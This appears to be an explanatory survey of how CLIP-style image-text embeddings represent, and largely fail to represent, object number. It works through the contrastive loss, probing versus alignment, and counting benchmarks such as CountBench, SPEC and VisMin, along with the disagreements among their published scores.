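# Neglect of object number in CLIP-style image-text embeddings

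## What would it mean for an image-text embedding to represent number?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It turns pictures and short texts into vectors (long lists of numbers, also called embeddings) and is trained to place a picture's vector close to that of its caption. Engineers use CLIP and its successors to search image collections with a phrase, to sort pictures into categories without labelled examples, and to build image generators. The vectors encode what kind of thing a picture shows much more strongly than how many there are, so a photograph of three dogs can be about as close to "six dogs playing in the yard" as to "three dogs playing in the yard".

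Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and reported in the same paper that it struggles to count the objects in an image. They added that people without special training count reliably, so the model had plenty of room for improvement. This struggle could have several quite different causes. The number might be missing from the image's vector, or it might be there in a form that the comparison with captions never uses. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the model works.

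### Two encoders and one space

CLIP is the best-known contrastive image-text model. Such models consist of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. *CLIP-Count* (Jiang, Liu and Chen, 2023) describes the image encoder of one common version. It divides the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch (the patch features) and another 768 for the whole picture. The patch features are then dropped, and a linear projection (multiplication by a matrix) reduces the whole-picture feature to 512 numbers, which are the picture's embedding.

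The text encoder splits the caption into word pieces and processes them together. It keeps only the vector at a marker that closes the caption, and a linear projection of its own maps this to 512 numbers as well. Pictures and captions now have vectors of the same size in one shared embedding space. The usual measure of closeness there is cosine similarity. For a picture vector $x$ and a caption vector $y$ it is

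$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

The two encoders work separately, so a picture gets the same vector whichever caption it is later compared with. A caption can match on the count only if the vector's 512 numbers already encode it. The image encoder can't re-examine the picture in light of a caption, as a person can look again at a photograph after being asked "how many dogs?"

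### The contrastive loss

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs, and they set $N$ to 32,768. Let $v_i$ be the vector of picture $i$ and $t_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_{ij}=v_i\cdot t_j$ be their cosine similarity. The symmetric contrastive loss, which the paper gives as pseudocode, is then

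$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The similarity $s_{ii}$ belongs to a true pair. The sum in the first fraction runs over all captions in the batch, so the fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of picture $i$. The sum in the second runs over all pictures, which gives the probability of the true picture for caption $i$. The loss falls as both probabilities rise. Training therefore pulls together the 32,768 true pairs in each batch and pushes apart the more than one billion mismatched pairs.

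The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature. Dividing by a small $\tau$ magnifies small differences in similarity, so captions with nearly equal similarities can get very different probabilities. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the rest of the model; Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability, and one whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets about 22,000 times the probability.

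The loss formula has no term for objects, colours or numbers. A number word helps lower the loss only if it helps distinguish the true caption from 32,767 wrong ones, and the nouns may well be enough for that.

### Three dogs, step by step

The same embeddings can classify pictures without further training, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot use. The user writes a caption for each possible answer, often from a template such as "A photo of a {label}", computes vectors for the captions and the picture, and picks the answer whose caption vector is most similar to the picture's. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) applies this procedure to number under the name zero-shot count classification.

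Suppose a photograph of three dogs has the caption "three dogs playing in the yard". Swapping the number word gives counterfactual captions, such as "two dogs playing in the yard" and "four dogs playing in the yard". These differ from the true caption only in the number, so recognizing the dogs and the yard doesn't help to choose between them. The image encoder computes a vector for the photograph, the text encoder computes one for each caption, and the dot product of the image vector with each caption vector gives their similarity. Multiplying the similarities by 100 and applying the softmax (exponentiate each, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities. The scores below are invented, for two imaginary models.

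| Number word in the caption | Model A: similarity (invented) | Model A: probability | Model B: similarity (invented) | Model B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.274 | 0.33 | 0.266 | 0.07 |
| three | 0.271 | 0.24 | 0.290 | 0.77 |
| four | 0.268 | 0.18 | 0.267 | 0.08 |
| five | 0.266 | 0.15 | 0.262 | 0.05 |
| six | 0.262 | 0.10 | 0.258 | 0.03 |

Model A ranks the "two" caption highest, which is wrong, while Model B ranks "three" highest. The temperature affects how confident the result looks but not which caption ranks first, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

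One right answer is little evidence that an embedding represents number. A model that ranks "two" first for every picture of dogs will score perfectly on pairs of dogs and fail on every other number of dogs. A fair test therefore needs pictures with many different counts in roughly equal shares. CountBench meets this requirement with 540 web images, 60 for each count from two to ten. Random guessing among the nine number words would be right one time in nine.

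### Decodable, encoded, aligned

Saying that a model "does not represent number" because it fails this test conflates three claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

One claim is that the count can be decoded from the image features. The standard test is a linear probe. A researcher computes features for pictures with known counts, leaving the encoder unchanged ("frozen"), trains a linear classifier or regressor to predict the count from those features, and then tests it on new pictures. A classifier learns weights $w_n$ and an offset $b_n$ for each count $n$, and predicts the $n$ with the largest $w_n\cdot v+b_n$, where $v$ is the image's feature vector. Radford and colleagues, who compared image models in general, preferred linear classifiers to retraining the whole network because retraining can repair gaps in the features and so hide them, while a linear classifier is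 too inflexible to do so.

A claim that a model represents number also needs to specify where in the model. A probe on the patch features and a probe on the final 512-dimensional embedding test different things, because the count could be readable from the patches but not from the final embedding, which is the only vector compared with the captions.

Another claim is that the text vector encodes the number word in the caption. If "three dogs" and "six dogs" had identical vectors, any image would score the same against both captions, however good the image encoder was. This claim can also be tested with a probe, trained to recover the number word from caption vectors.

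Alignment is the claim that zero-shot classification actually tests. The right number must raise the similarity. Write $v_2$ and $v_3$ for the vectors of a picture of two dogs and a picture of three, and $t_2$ and $t_3$ for the captions "two dogs" and "three dogs", all of length 1. For the model to get both pictures right, $v_3\cdot(t_3-t_2)$ must be positive and $v_2\cdot(t_3-t_2)$ negative. Subtracting the one from the other gives a necessary condition,

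$$(v_3-v_2)\cdot(t_3-t_2)>0.$$

For an image-text embedding to represent number, adding a third dog to a picture must move the picture's vector in at least partly the same direction as changing "two" to "three" moves the caption's. The count can be decoded from pictures as long as their vectors differ consistently with the count, and the number word is encoded as long as it changes the caption's vector. Both conditions can hold even if the two changes are perpendicular, and 512 dimensions leave a lot of room for that.

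A toy example with three dimensions shows how number can be decodable from both image and text embeddings without affecting which caption matches a picture. Let the first component stand for dogs, the second for the count in pictures and the third for the number word in captions. The picture of two dogs is (1, 0.2, 0) and the picture of three is (1, 0.3, 0), while the captions are (1, 0, 0.2) for "two dogs" and (1, 0, 0.3) for "three dogs". A probe can recover the count perfectly from the second component of the pictures, and the number word from the third component of the captions. But the picture of three dogs has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with "two dogs" and 0.92 with "three dogs". For the picture of two dogs, the figures are 0.96 and 0.94. "Two dogs" scores higher whichever picture is used, because every dot product is 1 and the vector for "two dogs" is shorter than the one for "three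 dogs" before scaling.

Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification is also a linear classifier on the image vector, with no offsets and with weights that come from the text encoder. The caption vector $t_n$ serves as the weight vector, in place of the probe's $w_n$. If a probe on the final image vector succeeds and zero-shot classification fails, then weights that separate the counts exist, but the text encoder does not produce them.

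Something like this does happen in CLIP with a different property, which colour goes with which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, each with a true caption and a caption that swapped the two colours. The true caption scored higher in 56% of cases, where chance is 50%. Yet linear probes recovered the colour of a given object, out of eight possible colours, with 96% accuracy from the image vector and 100% from the text vector. The test scenes used colour-object combinations that were absent from the probes' training, so memorising combinations would not have helped. Applying a linear transformation to the text vectors, without changing either encoder, then improved the matching of captions to pictures.

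That is a precedent for the distinction, and a good reason not to judge an encoder by a matching test alone. It isn't evidence about counts, though, because the same model may well handle colour and number differently.

A linear probe can fail even when the embedding represents the count, because the count may be encoded nonlinearly. A successful probe may be detecting something that correlates with the count, since three dogs usually fill more of a photograph than one does. A large vector also gives a probe so many directions to use that it might find almost anything. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this last possibility by training encoders to recognise which attributes were present but not which object had them. Probes on those encoders' image vectors reached only 66%, against 96% for CLIP, so vector size alone does not explain CLIP's high score.

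### Exact number and a sense of more and fewer

"Represents number" is also ambiguous between exact and approximate representation, a distinction psychologists draw in people. An exact representation distinguishes seven from eight, while an approximate one confuses them but still distinguishes seven from fifteen. When people approximate, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number (Weber's law), so how well they can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio rather than the difference. According to *Grouping Mechanisms in Numerosity Perception*, approximation occurs in many animal species and in all human cultures, whereas finding the exact size of a large set requires a counting procedure and seems to exist only in cultures with counting symbols.

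Small sets are an exception, because people can give the exact number of up to about four objects almost at once and with hardly an error, an ability called subitizing. *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation* reports that each additional item typically adds around 50 to 80 milliseconds in sets of up to four, and around 200 to 300 milliseconds from five upwards, about the time an adult needs to recite the next number word. In *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers* (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2023), 17 neurosurgical patients saw up to nine dots for half a second and judged whether the number was odd or even. Errors and response times stayed low for one to four dots and then climbed, with the curves bending at about 3.7 dots for errors and 3.6 for response times.

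A common explanation for the limit of about four is that the visual system can pick out only three or four things at a glance as separate individuals, and up to that limit people don't need to count. Kutter and colleagues also recorded from single neurons and found that those tuned to small numbers responded more selectively, with a boundary around four, which they take as a sign of two separate mechanisms. Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024) argue for a single mechanism in *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*. In their mathematical model, vision can record only a limited amount of information about where objects are. This is enough to represent a few objects exactly, but with more objects, both the locations and the total become less precise. The model reproduces both subitizing and Weber's law, so a change near four in how people's errors grow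 can't show whether there are one or two mechanisms.

On either account, three dogs is an easy case for a person, but a test that runs from two to ten also includes numbers that people must count or estimate. An embedding could also represent some differences in number better than others. If picture vectors shift steadily in one direction as objects are added, a probe could tell three dogs from nine but still confuse eight with nine. Accuracy doesn't show this, because it treats "four" and "nine" as equally wrong for a picture of three. The average distance between the predicted and true counts does show it, as does a table of which numbers the model mistakes for which.

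Even the rough sense of representing number requires a control for visual features that vary with number. Kutter and colleagues included displays in which the total area and density of the dots stayed constant whatever their number, so that patients could not answer from how much of the screen the dots covered. Ordinary photographs are not controlled in this way, so an embedding that appears to track number in them may be tracking area or density instead.

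## How well do CLIP-style models pick the right number on CountBench?

CountBench consists of ordinary web pictures, so it does not control for area or density. In 2023, CLIP picked the right number for just under a third of the pictures. Later runs of CLIP and its open copies have scored between 21% and 64%, but these scores are hard to compare because the test varied between runs as well as the models.

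### From 400 million captions to 540

Roni Paiss and six colleagues built CountBench for *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. They kept only captions containing a number word from "two" to "ten", because they had noticed that digits and numbers above ten mostly referred to dates, times and addresses.

A number word may still refer to something that the picture doesn't show. The team therefore ran an object detector (a program that finds and labels the things in a picture) on every image, and kept a pair only if the count of the most frequently detected kind of object matched the number in the caption. More than 158,000 images passed for "two", but only about 100 for "ten". The team cut the set to between 100 and 200 images per number, checked each one by eye, and balanced the set again, leaving 60 pairs for each of the nine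 numbers. The captions include "three candles" and "Photo of seven pubs in Paddington".

Using the detector favours clear pictures, because it is likely to miscount objects that overlap or blur. The team wanted this, since hidden or tiny objects would make the test harder for reasons unrelated to number. CountBench scores therefore measure performance on easy pictures.

The paper scores models by zero-shot count classification with nine captions for each picture, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. It also gives the mean deviation, the average distance between the chosen number and the true one. Random guessing would give a mean deviation of 2.96, while always answering "six" would give only 2.22 because six is in the middle of the range.

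### The scores of 2023 and 2024

The team first tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. (ViT stands for vision transformer, the type of image encoder; B is the "base" size, and 32 is the patch width in pixels.) It chose the right caption for 171 of the 540 pictures (31.67%), with a mean deviation of 1.53. BASIC-S, a contrastive image-text model from Google, was right on 17.97%, and its mean deviation of 2.13 was hardly better than that of answering "six" every time.

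CLIP and BASIC-S recognise objects about equally well, scoring 62.93% and 59.70% on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, so models that are similarly good at recognising objects aren't necessarily similarly good with numbers. Fine-tuning on the team's own general web data with the usual contrastive loss did little for CLIP, which reached 32.94% on CountBench, while BASIC-S reached 22.75%. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model with counterfactual captions raised its score to 75.93%.

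Other models also have this weakness. In *UniBench*, Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024) ran 59 openly available models on 53 tests, including CountBench, and found that the models generally struggled with counting.

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* includes a confusion matrix for CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model than the one that scored 31.67%. The matrix has a row for each of the nine true numbers and a column for each answer, with correct answers on the diagonal. The model does reasonably well on two to four objects and fails on larger numbers. This limit is close to the number of objects people can recognize instantly, without counting. The team suspects the two limits are connected because people seldom write an exact number in a caption when they would have to count.

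The matrix gives only rough accuracies because each row has just 60 pictures. The standard error of a single row can reach 6.5 percentage points, so the accuracies for, say, "six" and "seven" would have to differ by about 18 points before the difference meant much. The broad drop in accuracy after four is a safer finding than any ranking of the numbers above it.

The team also used CLIP to search parts of LAION-400M for phrases such as "a photo of six dogs". For numbers above three, the top results often showed arbitrary numbers of objects, and the same pictures often came back for several different numbers. These results are examples, not measurements, because the collection had no labels for true counts.

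Two other groups then scored the same CLIP ViT-B/32 on CountBench, also with the full captions. Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, got 27.5%. Zhang, Chen and Lee (2023), in *Zero-shot Improvement of Object Counting with CLIP*, got 21.03%.

### Sampling error and missing pictures

Some differences between scores are just luck in the choice of pictures. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ pictures right, the standard error of that share is

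$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3167\times 0.6833}{540}}\approx 0.020,$$

or 2 percentage points for the first CLIP score. As a rule of thumb, two scores of this kind from separate sets of pictures have to lie about 6 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. CLIP's lead of 13.7 points over BASIC-S easily exceeds that. The gap between 31.67% and 27.5% does not, while the one between 31.67% and 21.03% does.

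This measure doesn't apply to the reruns, though, because a trained model gives the same answers to the same pictures every time. If three groups had tested the same CLIP model on the same files in the same way, their scores would be identical, so something about the test must have changed.

An unnoticed difference in procedure seems a likelier explanation for the lower score than missing images. The team released CountBench as a list of web addresses with captions, and some of the links have since died. Mestha and colleagues found at least 30 of the 540 images missing, and when they asked for the files, they learned that company policy forbade sharing them. Even if the original run had been right on all 30, removing them would leave 141 right answers out of 510, or 27.6%. Dead links can therefore account for the lower score only if CLIP had been right on nearly every missing image, which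 is hard to believe when it was right on about a third of the images overall.

The score of 21.03% can't come from 540 images, because 113 right answers would give 20.93% and 114 would give 21.11%. It matches 82 out of 390, and the paper's other nine-number scores for that model also fit 390. Those for ViT-B/16, a model of the same size with smaller patches, fit 499. The paper gives the size of CountBench as 540, so these smaller totals are inferred from the decimals. If they are right, the models in that comparison were tested on different sets of images, and the odd result that ViT-B/16 (29.46%) beat the larger ViT-L/14 (22.56%) means little.

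Zhang and colleagues also ran an easier version with only the pictures and captions for two to five, where guessing gives 25%. ViT-L/14 scored 62.14%. Those pictures make up four-ninths of CountBench, so if the model had been as accurate on them in the full test, it would have scored 27.6% even if it got every larger number wrong, but it scored 22.56%. Unless the surviving pictures leaned heavily towards large numbers, the model must have matched some pictures of two to five objects to the added captions, "six" to "ten".

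### Shorter captions, higher scores

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues published the newest scores in February 2026, in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They used 507 CountBench images, as several of the others had gone offline by July 2025. They cut each caption by hand to a digit and a noun, so that "background photo of three light bulbs" became "3 light bulbs", and added rival captions with the other numbers from 2 to 10. They made these changes to measure counting alone, and because some models had seen the exact image-caption pairs in training. Their models came from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that its developers trained on LAION data. OpenAI has never published the training data for the original CLIP.

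| Scored by | Models | Captions | Pictures | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* | OpenAI CLIP | full, number as a word | 540 | 31.67% | – | – |
| Mestha and colleagues | OpenAI CLIP | full, number as a word | about 510 | 27.5% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI CLIP | full, number as a word | 390 or 499 (inferred) | 21.03% | 29.46% | 22.56% |
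| Kamath and colleagues | OpenCLIP | short, number as a digit | 507 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 64.1% |

Two even larger OpenCLIP models, ViT-g/14 and ViT-H/14, scored 59.0% and 60.0%. All these scores have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The three large models' scores are therefore too close to rank, and the 4.7-point difference between the two base models could also be due to chance. The gap between the base models and the large ones, at least 10.9 points, is too big to be due to chance.

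Every OpenCLIP model was tested on the same pictures, so the rule of thumb is a little too strict here. ViT-B/16 got 24 more pictures right than ViT-B/32. That net gain would be convincing if the two models had disagreed on only 30 pictures, but not if they had disagreed on 200. Finding out how often they disagreed would require both models' answers for each picture.

The scores for ViT-L/14 differ most, at 22.56% for OpenAI's version and 64.1% for OpenCLIP's. This 41-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but the models, captions and pictures all differed between the two runs, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

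Dead links can explain at most about 2 points of the gap between the original CLIP's 31.67% and OpenCLIP's 43.4%. They reduced the set from 540 pictures to 507. If the original CLIP had got all 33 missing pictures wrong, dropping them would raise its score to 33.7%. The remaining gap of about 10 points must have another cause.

Caption length could also affect the score. In "3 light bulbs" the number is one of three words, while in a shop listing it may be one of fifteen, and the text encoder represents the whole caption as a single vector. Only the order of the nine similarities matters, so a weaker influence of the number word would not by itself lower the score. Long captions lower it if the surrounding words change the effect of the number word in ways unrelated to the picture. One CountBench caption describes a "serving spoon set of six 1847 Rogers Ambassador pattern", and it isn't obvious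 how "six" affects the vector when "1847" comes right after it.

Changing number words to digits could have raised or lowered accuracy. Al-Tahan and colleagues counted numbers in the captions of LAION-400M and found each digit in 1.2 to 6 million captions, and each number word in 100,000 to 1.8 million. OpenCLIP models have thus been trained on far more captions containing "3" than "three". But if Paiss's team was right that digits in captions mostly give dates and addresses, much of that training did not teach the models to link digits to numbers of objects.

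Training data may also matter. Kamath and colleagues tested another OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, whose training data also included captions translated from other languages. On the same test pictures and captions, it scored 23.3%, about 20 points below the standard version. The two models may differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason not to treat any one score as typical of the architecture, or of contrastive training in general.

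CountBench also comes from LAION, so an OpenCLIP model may have trained on the test's picture of light bulbs, together with its true caption. It may have trained on it many times, since some OpenCLIP models processed 34 billion examples drawn from a set of about 2 billion, or roughly 17 passes through the data. Shortening the caption prevents a word-for-word match, but it doesn't undo the effect of training on the image encoder. If training moved that picture's vector towards "three light bulbs", it probably moved it towards "3 light bulbs" too, provided that the text encoder gives the two phrases similar vectors. Kamath and colleagues point out that their counting test originally came from OpenCLIP's training data. Nobody has measured how much of the 43% to 64% is due to this overlap. OpenAI's training set might contain some of the same pictures, but it is private, so outsiders can't check.

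An experiment to separate most of these causes would need only eight runs on about 500 pictures, with no training. One could score an OpenAI model and an OpenCLIP model of the same size on the same surviving pictures, using long and short captions, each with the number written as a word and as a digit. Separating the effect of test pictures seen in training would take new pictures, or a model whose developers had removed the CountBench images from its training set.

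### Grids, printed digits and stock phrases

As the number of objects rises, more of CountBench's pictures show simple, flat collections of objects instead of real-world scenes, a flaw that shorter captions don't fix. Pictures of two include zebras and hotel beds. Pictures of nine include sheets of round buttons, and grids are especially common for that number.

The team's explanation is that people rarely count the objects in a natural photograph when there are more than five or six, so the caption gives no number and the picture doesn't get into the collection. Someone who designs a sheet of nine icons lays them out in rows and can easily put "nine" in the caption.

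A model could exploit this bias without any sense of quantity, by linking the look of an icon sheet with the words "eight", "nine" and "ten", or a three-by-three grid with "nine". Some evidence suggests that models do learn such links. After the team fine-tuned CLIP on counting data with the same bias, its errors included pictures with objects in a grid typical of a different number. The team also trained an image generator on the fine-tuned model's text vectors. When prompted for nine objects, the generator missed by 1.06 on average, compared with about 1.8 for seven and for eight. The team attributed the smaller error for nine to the grids.

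The flaw also makes the confusion matrix harder to interpret. Comparing accuracy on "three" with accuracy on "nine" partly means comparing snapshots with product sheets. If the sheets are easier, accuracy falls more steeply with number than it appears to in the matrix. But the sheets could equally be harder, since CLIP's training data may contain fewer of them with a number in the caption.

Numbers printed in a picture offer another shortcut, because CLIP responds to text in images. When the team searched for "nine hearts", the results included an image of eleven hearts with a printed "9". That image came from the wider LAION-400M dataset, not from CountBench, and none of these papers reports how many CountBench pictures contain a printed number. Many of them are product photographs, and packaging often states how many items are inside. A short caption with a digit could strengthen this shortcut,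 because "9 hearts" matches a printed "9" more directly than "nine hearts" does.

The full captions also have weaknesses. Some contain set phrases, such as "Three little pigs" or, for paintbrushes, "all seven colors of the rainbow". A text encoder trained on thousands of copies of these phrases may give the familiar wording a vector unlike that of "five little pigs", which could favour the right caption whatever the picture shows. Repeating the test with mismatched pictures would show how often that happens. Other captions contain a second number. Replacing the number word in "five 5 holiday nail polishes" leaves the 5 in place, so a wrong caption such as "six 5 holiday nail polishes" contradicts itself. A listing of seven Brazilian coins also includes the word "two" twice.

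Cutting the captions down to a digit and a noun removes nearly all the clues in their wording. OpenCLIP still scores higher on the short captions than CLIP does on the long ones, so those clues are evidently not needed for a good score.

### Reading a score of 60%

OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 picked the right number for 60% of the pictures, more than five times the rate of guessing. A model insensitive to number could not get near that score on a balanced set, so ViT-H/14's picture and caption vectors must be at least partly aligned on number. "Neglect" in models of this kind therefore has to mean a weak response to number rather than no response.

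The score does not show that the model can tell all nine numbers apart. Suppose a model recognises every number up to $k$ perfectly and guesses at random among the larger ones. The numbers from two to $k$ contribute $(k-1)/9$ to its accuracy. The other $10-k$ numbers contribute one lucky guess in $10-k$, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{k-1}{9}+\frac{10-k}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{10-k}=\frac{k}{9}.$$

A model that recognises numbers up to three perfectly and guesses among the larger ones would score 33% on CountBench, about what CLIP scored in 2023. Perfect recognition up to four would give 44%, up to five 56% and up to six 67%. A model could therefore reach 60% by recognising small numbers reliably and treating all larger ones as "many". On CountBench, it may be able to recognise "many" just from an image looking like a product sheet.

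A model could also get the same score by being right 60% of the time at every number and off by one otherwise, which would make it a fairly good estimator across the whole range. Its mean deviation would be 0.4, compared with between 0.56 and 0.89 for the model with perfect small numbers. Kamath and colleagues report that the models did better on small numbers than on large ones, which is evidence against equal skill at every number but is consistent with many patterns between these two extremes.

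Kamath and colleagues gave the same test to pairs of expert annotators, who scored 100%. The best contrastive model missed more than a third of the pictures, even though they were clear, it had probably trained on some of them, and it was given the right noun and only nine numbers to choose from. Searching a large collection for "six dogs" is harder for the model, because pictures of five dogs, seven dogs and a printed 6 all compete for the top results.

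## Do controlled tests find the same weakness?

CountBench's pictures of nine objects differ from its pictures of two in more than number, and these other differences can raise or lower a model's score. Several groups have avoided this problem by generating pictures in which the number changes and nearly everything else stays the same. OpenAI's CLIP scores about as low on these tests as on CountBench. It does even worse at identifying where objects are.

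### Apples, silhouettes and dots

For *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 pictures of apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects in each. These numbers appear equally often and are the only possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 8.3% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32, which scored 31.67% in the first CountBench run, was right 20.39% of the time. This falls between the 16.7% expected from a model that recognised one of the twelve numbers perfectly and guessed among the rest and the 25% expected from one that recognised two.

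When CLIP was wrong, it missed by 24 objects on average, or by 2.97 times the true number. Always answering "11" would do slightly better, missing by 23 objects on average, or by 2.2 times the true number. CLIP's errors therefore give little sign that it can distinguish larger numbers of objects from smaller ones, even roughly. Fu and colleagues report that the three weakest of their seven models, including CLIP, tended to repeat a few answers whatever the picture showed.

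The pictures come in six versions, which separate number from some of the visual features that usually vary with it. In the basic version, every object measures 50 by 50 pixels, so more objects cover more area. A second shrinks the objects as their number rises to keep their total area constant. A third confines them within an outline of roughly constant length, so larger numbers look more crowded. The other three keep the basic layout but replace the objects with plain silhouettes, coloured dots or grey dots.

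Fu and colleagues' averages for each version combine CLIP with two generative vision-language models that did about as badly, so CLIP's own pattern could differ. The three models averaged 20.2% on the basic version, 20.9% with the constant outline, between 17% and 18% on the silhouettes and dots, and 32.2% with constant total area. If the models had relied on total area to judge number, removing that cue should have lowered their score, but they scored 12 points higher than on the basic version.

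One possible reason is that holding the total area constant creates a new cue, because a single object is very large and each of a hundred is tiny. Another is that the objects in small sets become easier to see. The canvas is 1,024 pixels wide and CLIP's input only 224, so a 50-pixel apple shrinks to about 11 pixels, a third of the width of one of ViT-B/32's patches. In the constant-area version, a lone apple still measures about 109 pixels after shrinking. CLIP's low overall score may therefore partly reflect low resolution. The objects in most of the pictures can be counted, since Qwen3VL-8B, a recent generative vision-language model, was right on 84% of them.

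### Nine versions of one scene

A test called SPEC uses larger objects and more realistic scenes. In *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) had an image generator draw single objects, such as a snowboard, and cut each one out of its background. They then pasted between one and nine onto a blank canvas and had a generator fill in the scene around them. They used the same background for all nine pictures in a set, generating it first and then extending it.

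Each of the 500 counting sets also has nine captions, from "a photo of one snowboard" to "a photo of nine snowboards". In image-to-text matching, as on CountBench, the model gets one picture and picks a caption. In text-to-image matching, it gets one caption and picks a picture. Guessing is right 11.1% of the time in either direction.

CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.1% from picture to caption and 23.2% from caption to picture. Peng and colleagues also tested three models that combine a contrastive loss with other training tasks. BLIP and CoCa scored between 35% and 38% in both directions, while FLAVA scored 14.4% and 21.2%. CLIP's counting scores are more than twice the chance level, although the paper describes the models' results on SPEC as close to chance.

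To check whether the artificial pictures had confused the models, Peng and colleagues had them name the object in each picture from a list of 80 categories. CLIP was right on 83.9% of the counting pictures, so it usually recognised the objects even when it got their number wrong.

### Scoring two pictures and two captions together

Other tests use only two pictures and two captions, but require the model to get several comparisons right at once. Take a picture of two dogs and a picture of three, with these invented cosine similarities:

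| | "two dogs" | "three dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of two dogs | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Picture of three dogs | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The text score gives a point if the model picks the right caption for both pictures. Here it picks "two dogs" for both, so it gets no point. The image score gives a point if the model picks the right picture for both captions. It does so here, because 0.29 is higher than 0.28 and 0.27 is higher than 0.26. The group score requires both, so this pair earns no point.

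If each picture counted separately, a model that always prefers "two" would be right on half of them, the same as random guessing. Its text score would be zero, while random guessing would get 25%. The text score alone can therefore reveal a fixed preference for one number word, the image score can reveal a fixed preference for one picture, and the group score can reveal both.

A little algebra separates these preferences from the model's response to number. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the picture of $i$ dogs and the caption with the number $j$, and define

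$$g=\tfrac12(s_{22}+s_{33}-s_{23}-s_{32}),\quad b=\tfrac12(s_{22}+s_{32}-s_{23}-s_{33}),\quad c=\tfrac12(s_{22}+s_{23}-s_{32}-s_{33}).$$

Here $g$ measures how much better the true pairs match than the false ones. It is half of $(v_3-v_2)\cdot(t_3-t_2)$, which must be positive for an embedding to represent number. The term $b$ is the model's preference for the "two" caption, whichever picture is shown, and $c$ is its preference for the picture of two dogs, whichever caption is used. The text score requires $g>|b|$, the image score requires $g>|c|$, and the group score requires both. In the example, $g$ is 0.01, $b$ is 0.02 and $c$ is zero. The model responds to number in the right direction, but its preference for the "two" caption is twice as strong.

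A model with random similarities has a one in six (16.7%) chance of earning a group point, because the two true pairs must have the two highest of the four similarities, and there are six equally likely pairs that could rank highest. A model can score well below 16.7% and still be at least as sensitive to number as a random one, because strong preferences for one caption or one picture push the score towards zero.

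*Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used this scoring in a benchmark called EqBen. Its counting items are computer-rendered scenes of toys and household objects, and the two pictures in each item show different numbers of objects, from one to five. People can recognise nearly all of these numbers at a glance. CLIP ViT-B/32 got a group score of 5.8%, and a CLIP model with a different type of image encoder got 5.2%.

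*VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) is a newer test whose pictures look more like everyday scenes. An image generator drew scenes from a planned layout, and another program then erased one or more objects. Each item had to pass four checks, with at least four of five human annotators agreeing on each. The checks covered whether the pictures looked natural and whether only the intended detail had changed. The benchmark has 589 counting items.

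| Counting items in VisMin | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random similarities | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.2% | 20.7% | 10.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.3% | 22.6% | 13.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 37.0% | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| CoCa | 60.1% | 35.8% | 28.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.0% | 47.0% | 38.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 61.8% | 57.1% | 44.1% |
| People | 89.0% | 96.8% | 86.4% |

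CLIP ViT-L/14's group score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is indistinguishable from chance. ViT-B/32 picked both captions correctly for 31.2% of the items, so it was right on at most 65.6% of the individual pictures, where guessing gives 50%. SigLIP, a later contrastive image-text model, did far better than CLIP but still fell well short of people. The size of the weakness therefore varies a good deal between models of this kind.

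All three CLIP models have a lower image score than text score. Since both scores depend on the same $g$, a preference for one picture must outweigh the response to number more often than a preference for one caption does. This may be partly because Awal and colleagues always made the picture with fewer objects by erasing some, and traces of the erasing could weaken its match with both captions. A picture with more dogs might also match the word "dogs" better.

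### Number compared with colour, size and position

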